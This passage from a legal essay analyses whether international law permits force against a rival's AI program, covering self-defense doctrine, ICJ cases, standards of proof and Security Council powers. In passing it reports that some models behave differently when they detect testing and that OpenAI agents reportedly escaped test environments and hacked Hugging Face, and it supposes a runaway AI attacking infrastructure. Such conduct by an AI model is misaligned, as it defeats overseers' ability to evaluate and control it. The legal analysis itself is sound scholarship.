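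The second step is the reasoning behind the last-window test, which is most persuasive when a first blow could disarm the victim. But it assumes that a state can only wait or attack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same fear of extinction and proposes a treaty to halt dangerous AI development. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes gathering the most powerful AI chips in a few data centers under international supervision. Its author accepts that force would back such a system, but wants that force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A surprise attack on a program that no treaty forbids would be none of these. So some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept the first step but not the fourth.

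### The old right of self-preservation

Many lawyers once accepted all four steps for threats of other kinds. In their 2026 article in Just Security, Cohen and Shany describe a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which drew on writers such as the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. On this view, a state's first legal and moral duty was to survive, which often took priority over its other obligations. Governments used the idea to justify preventive strikes, intervention in their neighbors' affairs, and the suppression of unrest that might spread across a border.

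The target of such an action could be a state that had done nothing wrong. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and carried off the fleet of neutral Denmark because it feared that Napoleon would seize the ships. Denmark then entered the war on Napoleon's side. In 1914 Germany invaded neutral Belgium on its way to France. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that the invasion broke international law, but said that necessity knows no law.

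Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the narrower right of self-defense but does not mention self-preservation. The Charter leaves threats that do not yet justify self-defense to the Security Council. Most international lawyers therefore think that the *Caroline* principles first limited the right of self-preservation and the Charter then ended it.

Cohen and Shany suggest that the idea that a threat to a state's survival can justify force may have survived without being openly invoked. They see traces of it in American practice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in Israel's conduct toward Iran, and perhaps in the word "inherent" in Article 51. They attribute its long absence to the Cold War, when one of the two superpowers protected most states, so few had to choose between obeying the law and surviving. They argue that Israel later faced this choice. Iran's leaders had called for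 Israel's destruction for decades, the Security Council did not act, and nearly all international lawyers held that Israel had to wait until an attack was at least imminent.

This is a serious complaint about the Security Council, but it doesn't establish a separate right. In Article 51, "inherent" describes the right of self-defense, and the same sentence ties that right to an armed attack. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 both threatened a state's existence, and ordinary self-defense already allowed each victim to respond with force. A right of self-preservation would add something only when nobody had attacked and no attack was imminent, and the Charter was designed to keep that decision from the state that feels threatened. Cohen and Shany themselves call a revival of the old right "highly problematic" because any state could abuse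 it. They would rather have international institutions deal with threats before they become existential.

### What the Nuclear Weapons opinion left open

The main modern authority for a survival exception is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that threatening or using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it declined to decide whether a state could lawfully do so in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its very survival was in danger. This passage appears in paragraph 105(2)(E), among the Court's formal conclusions, and paragraph 97 contains almost the same words.

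The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The dissenters opposed it for very different reasons. Koroma considered the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, 1996). Guillaume, the French judge, thought the Court should have openly recognized that a state may use them as a last resort. Higgins objected to leaving the central question unanswered (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*). All fourteen judges wrote separate opinions or statements (*Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*).

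In the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the judges disagreed about which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself. They agreed unanimously, in paragraph 105(2)(C), that using nuclear weapons is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. A threat to a state's survival therefore does not justify force without an armed attack. According to the Court, even the states that defended nuclear deterrence reserved a right to use these weapons only against "an armed attack threatening their vital security interests".

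*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* argues that if nuclear weapons could be lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would confine them to cases where the state's survival was at stake. A threat to survival is then an extra condition for using an exceptionally destructive weapon, and this requirement narrows the right of self-defense. The opinion leaves open whether a state losing a war of self-defense may use a nuclear weapon to avoid destruction, but it does not suggest that a state at peace may bomb a foreign data center.

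*Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) gave the clearest defense of the third step. Guillaume wrote that no legal system could take away a state's "right to defend its own existence", and compared this right to an absolute defense in criminal law. He then argued that if the Court had found no answer, the law must have no rule on the question, and that states may act as they wish where there is no rule. He relied on the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, which held that the rules binding states come from their own consent.

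Guillaume's argument is more persuasive about the use of nuclear weapons than about starting a war. In 1996 no treaty banned nuclear weapons for every state, so he could plausibly say that the law was silent. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter explicitly prohibits the first use of force, and every UN member has consented to the Charter. Guillaume himself wrote that states may use nuclear weapons, "or indeed any weapons", only under the Charter's conditions, in particular those of Article 51. His comparison with criminal law has the same limit, since a complete defense may be available to a person who kills an attacker but not to one who shoots a neighbor for buying a rifle.

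His reliance on consent also helps the state building the AI program. He quoted the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court held that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. A state that has never agreed to limit its AI program can cite that passage, even if the program is for military use.

A defender of the survival argument may well be right to predict that no government will let its country perish to obey a treaty, and that a law demanding this will lose respect. But a legal system can expect people to break a rule in desperate circumstances, and treat them leniently afterward, without giving everyone permission in advance. The third step is therefore believable as an account of how states behave, or as a reason for leniency, but the fourth does not follow from it.

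### When both rivals invoke survival

In the dominance setting, the rival could attack but has not done so, and it might never need to. A state with far better AI could outcompete others economically, win over their allies, or make them dependent on its technology. The weaker state might lose much of its independence this way without suffering an armed attack. The survival argument equates this gradual loss of power with an invasion.

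Both sides can also make this argument at the same time. Suppose one country is six months from completing a system that its neighbor believes will end the neighbor's independence. The neighbor prepares to bomb the data center. The first country learns of the plan and is convinced that, without the system, the neighbor will build one first and dominate it. Both governments sincerely believe that their survival is at stake. If that belief gives a right to use force, each country may bomb the other's AI facilities.

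The law of self-defense avoids this result, at least in principle, because one side can use force lawfully only if the other side's force is unlawful. An American tribunal at Nuremberg wrote that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense". In practice both sides often claim to be defending themselves, but a court or another government can examine who attacked whom. Neither could resolve two claims of self-preservation this way, because both might be true, and other states could not tell which side to help.

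Nuclear weapons make this problem worse. A state that strikes a nuclear-armed country to prevent a possible future danger could provoke an immediate attack that threatens its own existence.

### Harm by an AI system that nobody directed

When an AI escapes human control, there is no attacker who intends harm. Writers have begun to discuss what the law would allow. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Jon Truby has called for a legal and diplomatic plan for superintelligence that escapes human control. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity in negotiations with such a system.

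Whether a state has used force is easier to determine when the weapons are autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut after AI had identified the targets. He argues that international law governs human decisions and fails to cover this kind of violence. But people launched those drones at an area they had selected, expecting them to kill whoever was there, so there is little doubt that a state used force. If an AI system escapes from a laboratory and shuts down a foreign power grid, nobody has made a comparable decision.

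Most scholars who have considered the question think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force against the state it hits. Buchan (2026) rejects this requirement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, arguing that the test is whether the state's conduct caused the forcible effects, regardless of whether it acted intentionally or negligently.

One of Buchan's examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. China called the attack a blatant violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". This is weak evidence, because China did not specifically invoke the ban on force and may have been complaining about sovereignty and diplomatic protection. Recent statements on cyber operations are more helpful to Buchan. None of those he reviewed makes intention or negligence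 a condition of breaching Article 2(4), and Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". However, these statements concern operations that a state has deliberately launched, so they fit a cyberattack that spreads too widely much better than a laboratory accident.

Under the causation requirement in Buchan's approach, a state is responsible for harm only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct and a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen it. Harm from a reconnaissance drone that crashes in a forecast storm meets both conditions, but harm from a crash in freak weather meets only the first.

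Buchan applies this test to software that a state sends to copy files from a foreign network. The software learns from its surroundings and, on its own, deletes data or shuts the network down, though its developers never gave it that ability. In Buchan's view, the state is responsible if it released the software without being reasonably confident of how it would behave. It is also responsible if a technician at the target accidentally releases a Stuxnet-like program onto the internet, because the state could have foreseen the escape.

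If this reasoning extends to a government laboratory that loses control of its AI, the government would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable, especially if it had ignored warnings such as MIRI's. But the reasoning may not extend that far, because Buchan discusses systems that states deploy against or inside other states, not systems still being trained at home. If the laboratory is private, its conduct is not automatically attributable to the state. Unless the government was directing or controlling the work, its own breach might be only a failure to prevent harm.

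Even if Buchan's theory is right, it does not justify a strike before the AI system has done anything. It treats Article 2(4) as a rule about effects, so force occurs only when the effects do. Buchan thinks placing AI software with attack capabilities inside another state's networks is not yet a use of force, although it may be an unlawful threat. Training a model in one's own data center is even further from being a use of force.

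Self-defense also requires an armed attack, and intention may matter more for that requirement. In the 2003 oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice considered whether a mine had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. By contrast, Buchan notes that *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts all reasonably foreseeable effects when deciding whether a cyber operation is an armed attack. It is uncertain which approach would apply to a runaway AI system.

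Suppose that such a system has escaped from a government laboratory and is disabling hospitals and power stations in a neighboring country, where people are dying. The neighbor could reasonably argue that it is suffering an armed attack, but it would still have to show that a missile strike on the data center running the system is necessary. The government that hosts the data center probably wants to stop the system too and can cut off the center's electricity, so the neighbor should ask it to do that first.

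The neighbor's claim becomes much stronger if the host knows what the system is doing and refuses to shut it down, because the host has then chosen to let it continue. If the host is willing but unable to act, the neighbor could use the argument that British officials made about the *Caroline*, although states still disagree about how far that argument extends. The host might also consent to outside help, and the neighbor would then not need to claim self-defense.

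Under Buchan's approach, a state that tampers with another state's AI system can be the legal cause of the resulting harm if it could have foreseen that harm. For example, a government might corrupt a rival's training data to slow its AI program and prevent a loss of control. If the corrupted model then behaves in ways its developers cannot predict, escapes their control and damages a third country's power grid, that country could accuse the saboteur of using force against it. It might also have a claim against the developers' government if that government should have expected tampering.

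### "Illegal but legitimate"

A government might concede that an attack on an AI program would be unlawful but defend it as morally right. The idea that force can be "illegal but legitimate" comes from NATO's war over Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop atrocities against Kosovo's Albanian population. The following year, an independent international commission concluded that the intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not authorized it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

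Cohen and Shany see the same reasoning in reactions to Western attacks on Syria over its use of chemical weapons and to a West African force's interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Security Council approved the West African interventions only afterward. Cohen and Shany think this reasoning also helps explain the mild response to the 2026 attack on Iran. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters that January and had threatened its neighbors, so many governments no longer regarded it as a legitimate member of international society. The president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, said that international law "cannot be used to defend or justify a bloody dictatorship".

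Defenders of this approach argue that it allows action in an emergency without rewriting the rule. States can excuse one intervention and still insist that the next is unlawful. Defenders also argue that if the Security Council cannot act, the Charter's other aims, such as protecting human rights and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, should count too. A visible gap between law and morality can also show governments where the law needs reform.

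The risk is that every government trusts its own moral judgment. One leader may consider an intervention a duty while another considers it a crime, and the law exists partly because states disagree about such things. States also invoke precedents beyond the cases that produced them. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, President Vladimir Putin defended the annexation by citing Kosovo's separation from Serbia. Cohen and Shany also worry that subjective morality undermines the rule of law, but they warn that states will keep acting alone if international institutions cannot deal with serious threats.

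This defense would be hard to apply to an attack on an AI program. In Kosovo, NATO claimed to be protecting victims whom other governments could see. A state that attacks because it fears a rival's dominance would be protecting its own position, before anyone had suffered. An attack to prevent a loss of control over AI would be closer to Kosovo, because the attacker could say that it was protecting everyone, including the rival's population. To be believed, it would need to have tried diplomacy, shared its warnings with the rival, and stopped any comparable work of its own.

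Legitimacy is also a judgment that other governments make after an attack, so planners cannot know beforehand whether theirs will be considered legitimate. Even a favorable judgment would not change the victim's legal position. A missile that kills twelve people at a data center is still probably an armed attack, however good the motive, and the victim would keep its right to respond with force. Yugoslavia had little ability to strike back at NATO's members in 1999, but China and the United States could both retaliate against an attacker.

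## The evidence a state would need before using force

A government with a sound legal argument for attacking an AI program must still show that the facts support that argument. Most of those facts would come from its own intelligence agencies, and the attack would destroy some of the evidence. International law is clear about who must prove the facts but much less clear about how strong the proof must be.

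### What the United States could not prove in *Oil Platforms*

In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and the United States attacked two more groups of platforms. Both times it told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense. Iran later sued the United States over the attacks.

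In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove that it had suffered an armed attack for which Iran was responsible. The court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile that the United States blamed on Iran, because the American claim would fail if the evidence against Iran was insufficient.

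The United States had no fragments of the missile, and its satellite images of the alleged Iranian launch sites were too unclear to persuade the judges. A Kuwaiti officer testified, ten years after the event, that he had seen the missile pass overhead. The English version of his statement gave the missile's direction, but the Arabic version, which he had also signed, did not. The United States pointed out that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, had threatened three months before the attack to strike the United States if it did not leave the region. The Court replied that a threat does not show who carried out a later attack. It also gave little weight to the shipping and defense publications that blamed Iran, since many reports may all come from one source.

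The evidence about the mine was stronger. Naval forces had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", as both sides in the war were laying mines. It rejected the United States' self-defense argument, but also rejected Iran's claim that the American attacks had breached a commercial treaty.

### How strong the proof must be

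In a separate opinion in the same case (2003), Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had never said what standard of proof it was applying. She thought the evidence about the mine was "on any test rather weighty", and noted that the Court had spent fifteen paragraphs on the missile and only one on the mine. The Court's wording has varied. It asked for "conclusive evidence" in 1949 and "convincing evidence" in 1986, and in 2005 it dismissed some of Uganda's material as not "weighty and convincing".

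*Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* (Green) distinguishes four standards of proof that international courts have used. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) gives the percentages that lawyers sometimes attach to the equivalent standards in national courts.

- **Prima facie:** the evidence points toward the claim.
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the claim is more likely than not, so its probability is above 50 percent.
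- **Clear and convincing:** the claim is substantially more likely than not. This falls somewhere between the standards on either side of it, with no agreed figure.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the claim is virtually indisputable, which many writers put at 90 to 95 percent.

Green argues that the Court implicitly required clear and convincing evidence of an armed attack in 1986 and 2003, but was inconsistent in 2005. It rejected a sketch map of Ugandan positions in eastern Congo that year because the facts had to be "convincingly established", yet it seemed to judge an alleged Ugandan air operation elsewhere in Congo on the balance of probabilities. Bills finds that the Court generally requires more proof for more serious charges. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that some of the Court's phrases for standards of proof may be different names for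 the same few standards.

A state that plans to plead self-defense would do best to assume that it will need clear and convincing evidence. This standard is sensible because, as Green argues, a balance of probabilities is too weak a basis for starting a war, and a state in real danger cannot be expected to remove every reasonable doubt before it responds.

### Before the attack, at the Security Council and in court

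The Bethlehem principles call for a "reasonable and objective basis" for using force, but before an attack only the attacking government judges whether it has one. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States asked for "a measure of discretion" because it had believed in good faith that its attacks were necessary. The Court refused, holding that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective". Under that standard, an honest mistake about necessity does not make an attack lawful, though it may soften other governments' reactions.

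Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report it to the Security Council, but does not say that the report must include evidence. In 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, the United States told the Council it had "conclusive evidence" that mines found in the area had recently been manufactured in Iran. In 2003, the International Court of Justice found that this did not prove Iran had laid the mine that hit the ship. A state could likewise prove that a rival had built a dangerous AI model without proving that the rival was about to use it.

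If a court ever hears the case, it will examine the evidence years after the attack. Green accepts that a state may wait until after it has acted to produce its evidence, but it must have evidence to produce. A government that bombed a data center would need to have kept its intercepted messages, images and a record of how it interpreted them at the time.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must publish its intelligence. American and British legal advisers have said, when discussing cyberattacks, that international law does not require a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Publication can expose an informant or show a rival which of its networks are insecure. It could be especially damaging with AI, because the best evidence might come from an agent inside the laboratory or a stolen copy of the model.

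The main argument for disclosure is that governments decide for themselves when to claim self-defense, and they sometimes support false claims with bad evidence. If they keep that evidence secret, other states cannot check it. A government could reduce the risk to its sources by showing the evidence confidentially to Security Council members or independent experts, though no settled rule requires even confidential disclosure. But a state that discloses nothing cannot meet its burden of proof in court, and it gives other governments little reason to believe its claim.

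### Al-Shifa, Iraq and Iran

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and was helping to make chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was one soil sample, collected near the plant, containing a chemical used to make VX nerve agent. They initially said they knew of no commercial products made there, although the factory supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines.

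Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States objected and the Council sent none. In 1999 the United States released the frozen assets of the Al-Shifa factory's owner rather than defend the freeze in court. Nobody has since produced independent evidence that the plant made chemical weapons. Green, drawing on Mary Ellen O'Connell's research, lists the 1998 strikes among several for which the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence. Al-Shifa shows that such a claim means little when nobody else can test it.

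The United States disclosed far more before it invaded Iraq. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite photographs, recordings of intercepted conversations, and drawings of what he said were mobile biological weapons factories. The American legal case rested on earlier Council resolutions, so he was not trying to prove an armed attack. The claim about the mobile factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Powell cited three other sources, but American military intelligence had already labeled one of them a fabricator. After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear program and no stockpiles of the kind Powell had described.

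Disclosure let others check some of the claims. Powell said that Iraq's aluminum tubes were probably for enriching uranium, but acknowledged that experts disagreed. The following month, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA, which had inspectors in Iraq, told the Council that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

In Iran's case, the attackers' own public evidence fell short of their claims. In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". President Trump responded in June, "She's wrong," according to Roll Call (2026). The IAEA reported on May 31 that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. But the agency had found no evidence of a current illicit nuclear program, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted.

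In March 2026, after the second war had begun, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. TIME (2026) contrasted this with written testimony by Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the American strikes of June 2025. In her *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she instead said that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that she also said Iran "maintained intention" to restore enrichment but did not say whether the intelligence agencies considered that a threat. Just Security noted that the director of the National Counterterrorism Center had resigned the day before she testified, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

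Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on March 2 that the agency did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*). He told the agency's board the same day that inspectors had not had access to Iran's declared enriched uranium for more than eight months (IAEA, 2026), so the agency could not confirm that Iran had not diverted it. These statements are consistent, because without access the agency could neither clear Iran nor show that it was building a bomb. Dawn reported that inspectors could not determine whether Iran intended to build one. In June, after three months of war, the agency's assessment had changed little and the uranium was still missing (Reuters, 2026).

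There was strong evidence that Iran could enrich uranium to high levels and had broken its safeguards obligations. The public evidence that it had decided to build a bomb was weak, and neither Israel nor the United States published proof that Iran planned to use one. In place of that evidence, the United States argued that nobody could safely assume Iran would hold back, which in effect required Iran to prove its good intentions. This reversed the burden of proof, which Xu argues lay on Israel and the United States.

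### What a state would have to prove about an AI program

A state that attacked an AI program would have to prove at least four things, and only some of them are visible from outside.

| What the state must show | What it could observe | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, chip purchases | What the chips are computing, and work split across several sites |
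| It is near a dangerous capability | The size of the computing cluster, published models and research | Test results for unreleased models, new training methods |
| The rival intends harm or cannot keep control | Speeches, military contracts, published safety policies | Orders, secret plans, internal safety tests |
| Nothing short of force would work | The state's own record of warnings and offers | How the rival would answer an offer nobody has made |

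The easiest thing to show is that the project exists. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that data centers and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to hand over logs of how they use their chips. Chips could also use cryptography to confirm what kind of work they have done without revealing a company's training methods. But the logs and chip checks depend on the rival's cooperation, and Daley warns that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubt about compliance. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

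Without such cooperation, a large data center proves very little, because its chips can do civilian or military work. A satellite could show that a site uses a lot of electricity but not what the electricity is for. Even proof of some military use might not be enough. In *Oil Platforms*, Iran admitted that it had some military personnel and equipment on one group of platforms, but the Court was not persuaded that this made them military installations. By the same reasoning, an army's account with a cloud company would not make the company's data center a weapons program.

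It is harder to show that a project is close to a dangerous capability. The size of a training run is only a rough guide, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. Even developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Those tests can miss abilities that the testers did not know how to bring out, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A foreign government usually cannot run the tests unless it has stolen the model. In her 2026 testimony, Gabbard called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, but did not say that China was close to a decisive advantage or planned to attack anyone with it. Such a general ranking would not support a claim of self-defense.

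In the dominance setting, the rival has no plan to attack, so a state could not prove one. In the loss-of-control setting, the best evidence would be failed safety tests or staff warnings from inside the laboratory. An employee who passed these on could be telling the truth, but after the false claims of the Iraqi informant Curveball, a government should want to see the test results before acting on one person's account.

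The state has the most control over the evidence that nothing short of force would work, because it can record its own attempts at other means. In *Oil Platforms* the Court held it against the United States that it had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. A government that had never raised a rival's training run with the rival would have the same problem. A government that had held talks would need to explain why it stopped. Davenport reports that American and Iranian negotiators met two days before the 2026 war began, and that Oman's foreign minister described "substantial progress", though American officials said Iran was not serious about a deal. A government may have a good military reason not to ask for talks, since asking could reveal what it knows and give the rival time to hide its work, but that does not prove that talks would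 have failed.

### How often a warning sign would be wrong

Even a good indicator may not give a state enough evidence to use force. Suppose that 5 percent of large AI projects are dangerous, meaning that they will soon produce a system that could disarm other states or escape control. Suppose also that an intelligence agency has an indicator, based on power use, chip purchases and intercepted messages, that flags 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but with them about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless.

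Out of 1,000 projects, 50 would be dangerous, and the indicator would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless projects. The probability that a flagged project is dangerous is therefore:

45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32 percent

Only about one in three of the projects the agency flags is dangerous, so a government that fired a missile at every flagged project would usually hit a harmless one. Because a flagged project is more likely harmless than dangerous, the agency's evidence falls well short of clear and convincing. If that standard requires a probability of roughly 75 percent, which is an assumption, the agency has less than half of what it needs.

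A second indicator with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 81 percent if its errors were independent of the first one's. But if both relied on the same informant, the second might add nothing, leaving the probability at 32 percent. The claims about Iraq's mobile factories had this weakness, and the Court's warning about many reports from one source applies here.

The starting assumption matters just as much. If 25 percent of large projects were dangerous instead of 5 percent, a single flag would raise the probability to 75 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on all the intelligence and still disagree about whether it met the standard. Analysts can study past cases of nuclear programs, but nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI projects from which to estimate either the starting figure or the error rates.

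The 81 percent figure would not be enough to justify a strike either, because it measures only whether the project is dangerous, not whether the rival has decided to attack or whether negotiation would fail.

A 32 percent risk is an excellent reason to demand talks, spend more on intelligence or stop selling chips to the project, and a government can do all of these without proving an armed attack. Someone who fears superintelligence might answer that the risk also justifies force, because 32 percent is far too high to accept when the possible harm is so great. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that the United States should treat even a 1 percent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. This argument has some merit, because waiting for strong proof makes little sense if the proof will arrive too late.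 But a mistaken strike could also do harm, which between nuclear powers might include the catastrophe the attacker hoped to prevent.

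## Authorization by the Security Council or by treaty

A government whose evidence is too weak for a self-defense claim can still take that evidence to the UN Security Council. The Council does not need proof of an armed attack to authorize force, and the Charter sets no standard of proof for its decisions. States could also agree in advance, by treaty, to permit force against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such a treaty.

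### The Council's powers

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council can find one even if the state concerned has broken no rule. It has applied the term to terrorism, to the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, in 2014, to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Ebola case is a useful precedent for the loss-of-control setting because nobody had planned the outbreak. A rival's approaching military dominance could also qualify if enough members agreed.

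After that finding, Article 41 lets the Council order measures that do not involve armed force, and all UN members must carry them out. The Council could ban chip sales to a country, freeze its AI developers' assets or demand that the country let inspectors into its data centers. Article 42 lets the Council turn to force if it considers that such measures have failed or would be inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first. The Charter's drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal, but no member ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council authorizes willing states instead, as it did in 1990 when it allowed them to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A similar resolution could make the missile strike lawful under the Charter.

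Resolution 687, which the Council adopted in April 1991 after Iraq's defeat, is the fullest model for ordering a state to disarm. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, let international inspectors destroy them, and give up any nuclear weapons work. Sanctions were to stay in place until it complied. A similar resolution on AI might require a state to list its large chip clusters, stop certain training runs and accept permanent monitoring.

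The inspections largely worked, as American searches after 2003 showed, but Iraq had destroyed some weapons in secret and could not prove that they were gone. Proving that a state had obeyed an order to delete an AI model would be even harder, because the state could keep a copy on a few disks. Governments also disagreed about who could enforce Resolution 687. In December 1998, after inspectors reported obstruction, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, citing the Council's earlier resolutions as authority. Russia and China objected that the Council had not authorized the attack.

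The Council avoided that ambiguity with Iran. When it imposed sanctions on the Iranian nuclear program in December 2006, it stated that it was acting under Article 41, and in its 2010 resolution it added that nothing in the text compelled states to use force. The Council therefore did not authorize any state to attack Iran for defying its resolutions.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China said the move was invalid. Negotiators could write similar automatic penalties into an AI agreement if all five permanent members accepted them at the start.

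### What the veto rules out

Under the Charter, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China can therefore each veto such measures against their own AI programs, an ally, or a foreign data center that their companies use. The General Assembly can recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but it cannot order it, and most lawyers doubt that its recommendation could make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

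Joint action is more plausible against a weaker state or a private group. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first nuclear test in 2006. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. If a criminal network assembled thousands of AI chips in a small country whose government would not intervene, Washington and Beijing might both want the project stopped. The Council could then order the government to close the project and authorize force if the government refused.

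The veto leaves the Council least able to act where superintelligence is most likely to appear first. The Council could authorize the bombing of an amateur project in a poor country while a veto protected two much more advanced programs. The poor country could fairly complain of unequal treatment, but the resolution against it would still be legally binding.

### AI at the United Nations up to late 2026

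The Council has discussed AI but has not treated any AI program as a threat to the peace. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and its second in December 2024, under the United States', according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired a high-level debate in September 2025. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement at the end of that year recognizing AI's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly.

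On September 23, 2026, France convened the first Council meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the risk of losing control of them. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Days earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

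The invited speakers asked for common standards and shared information, not enforcement. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast systems for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

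Even these requests met resistance. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had already called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

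China's position is less clear. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But its ambassador told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). A government with this view would not readily vote to shut down another country's AI program. The United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, which suggests they can cooperate when neither has to accept an outside authority.

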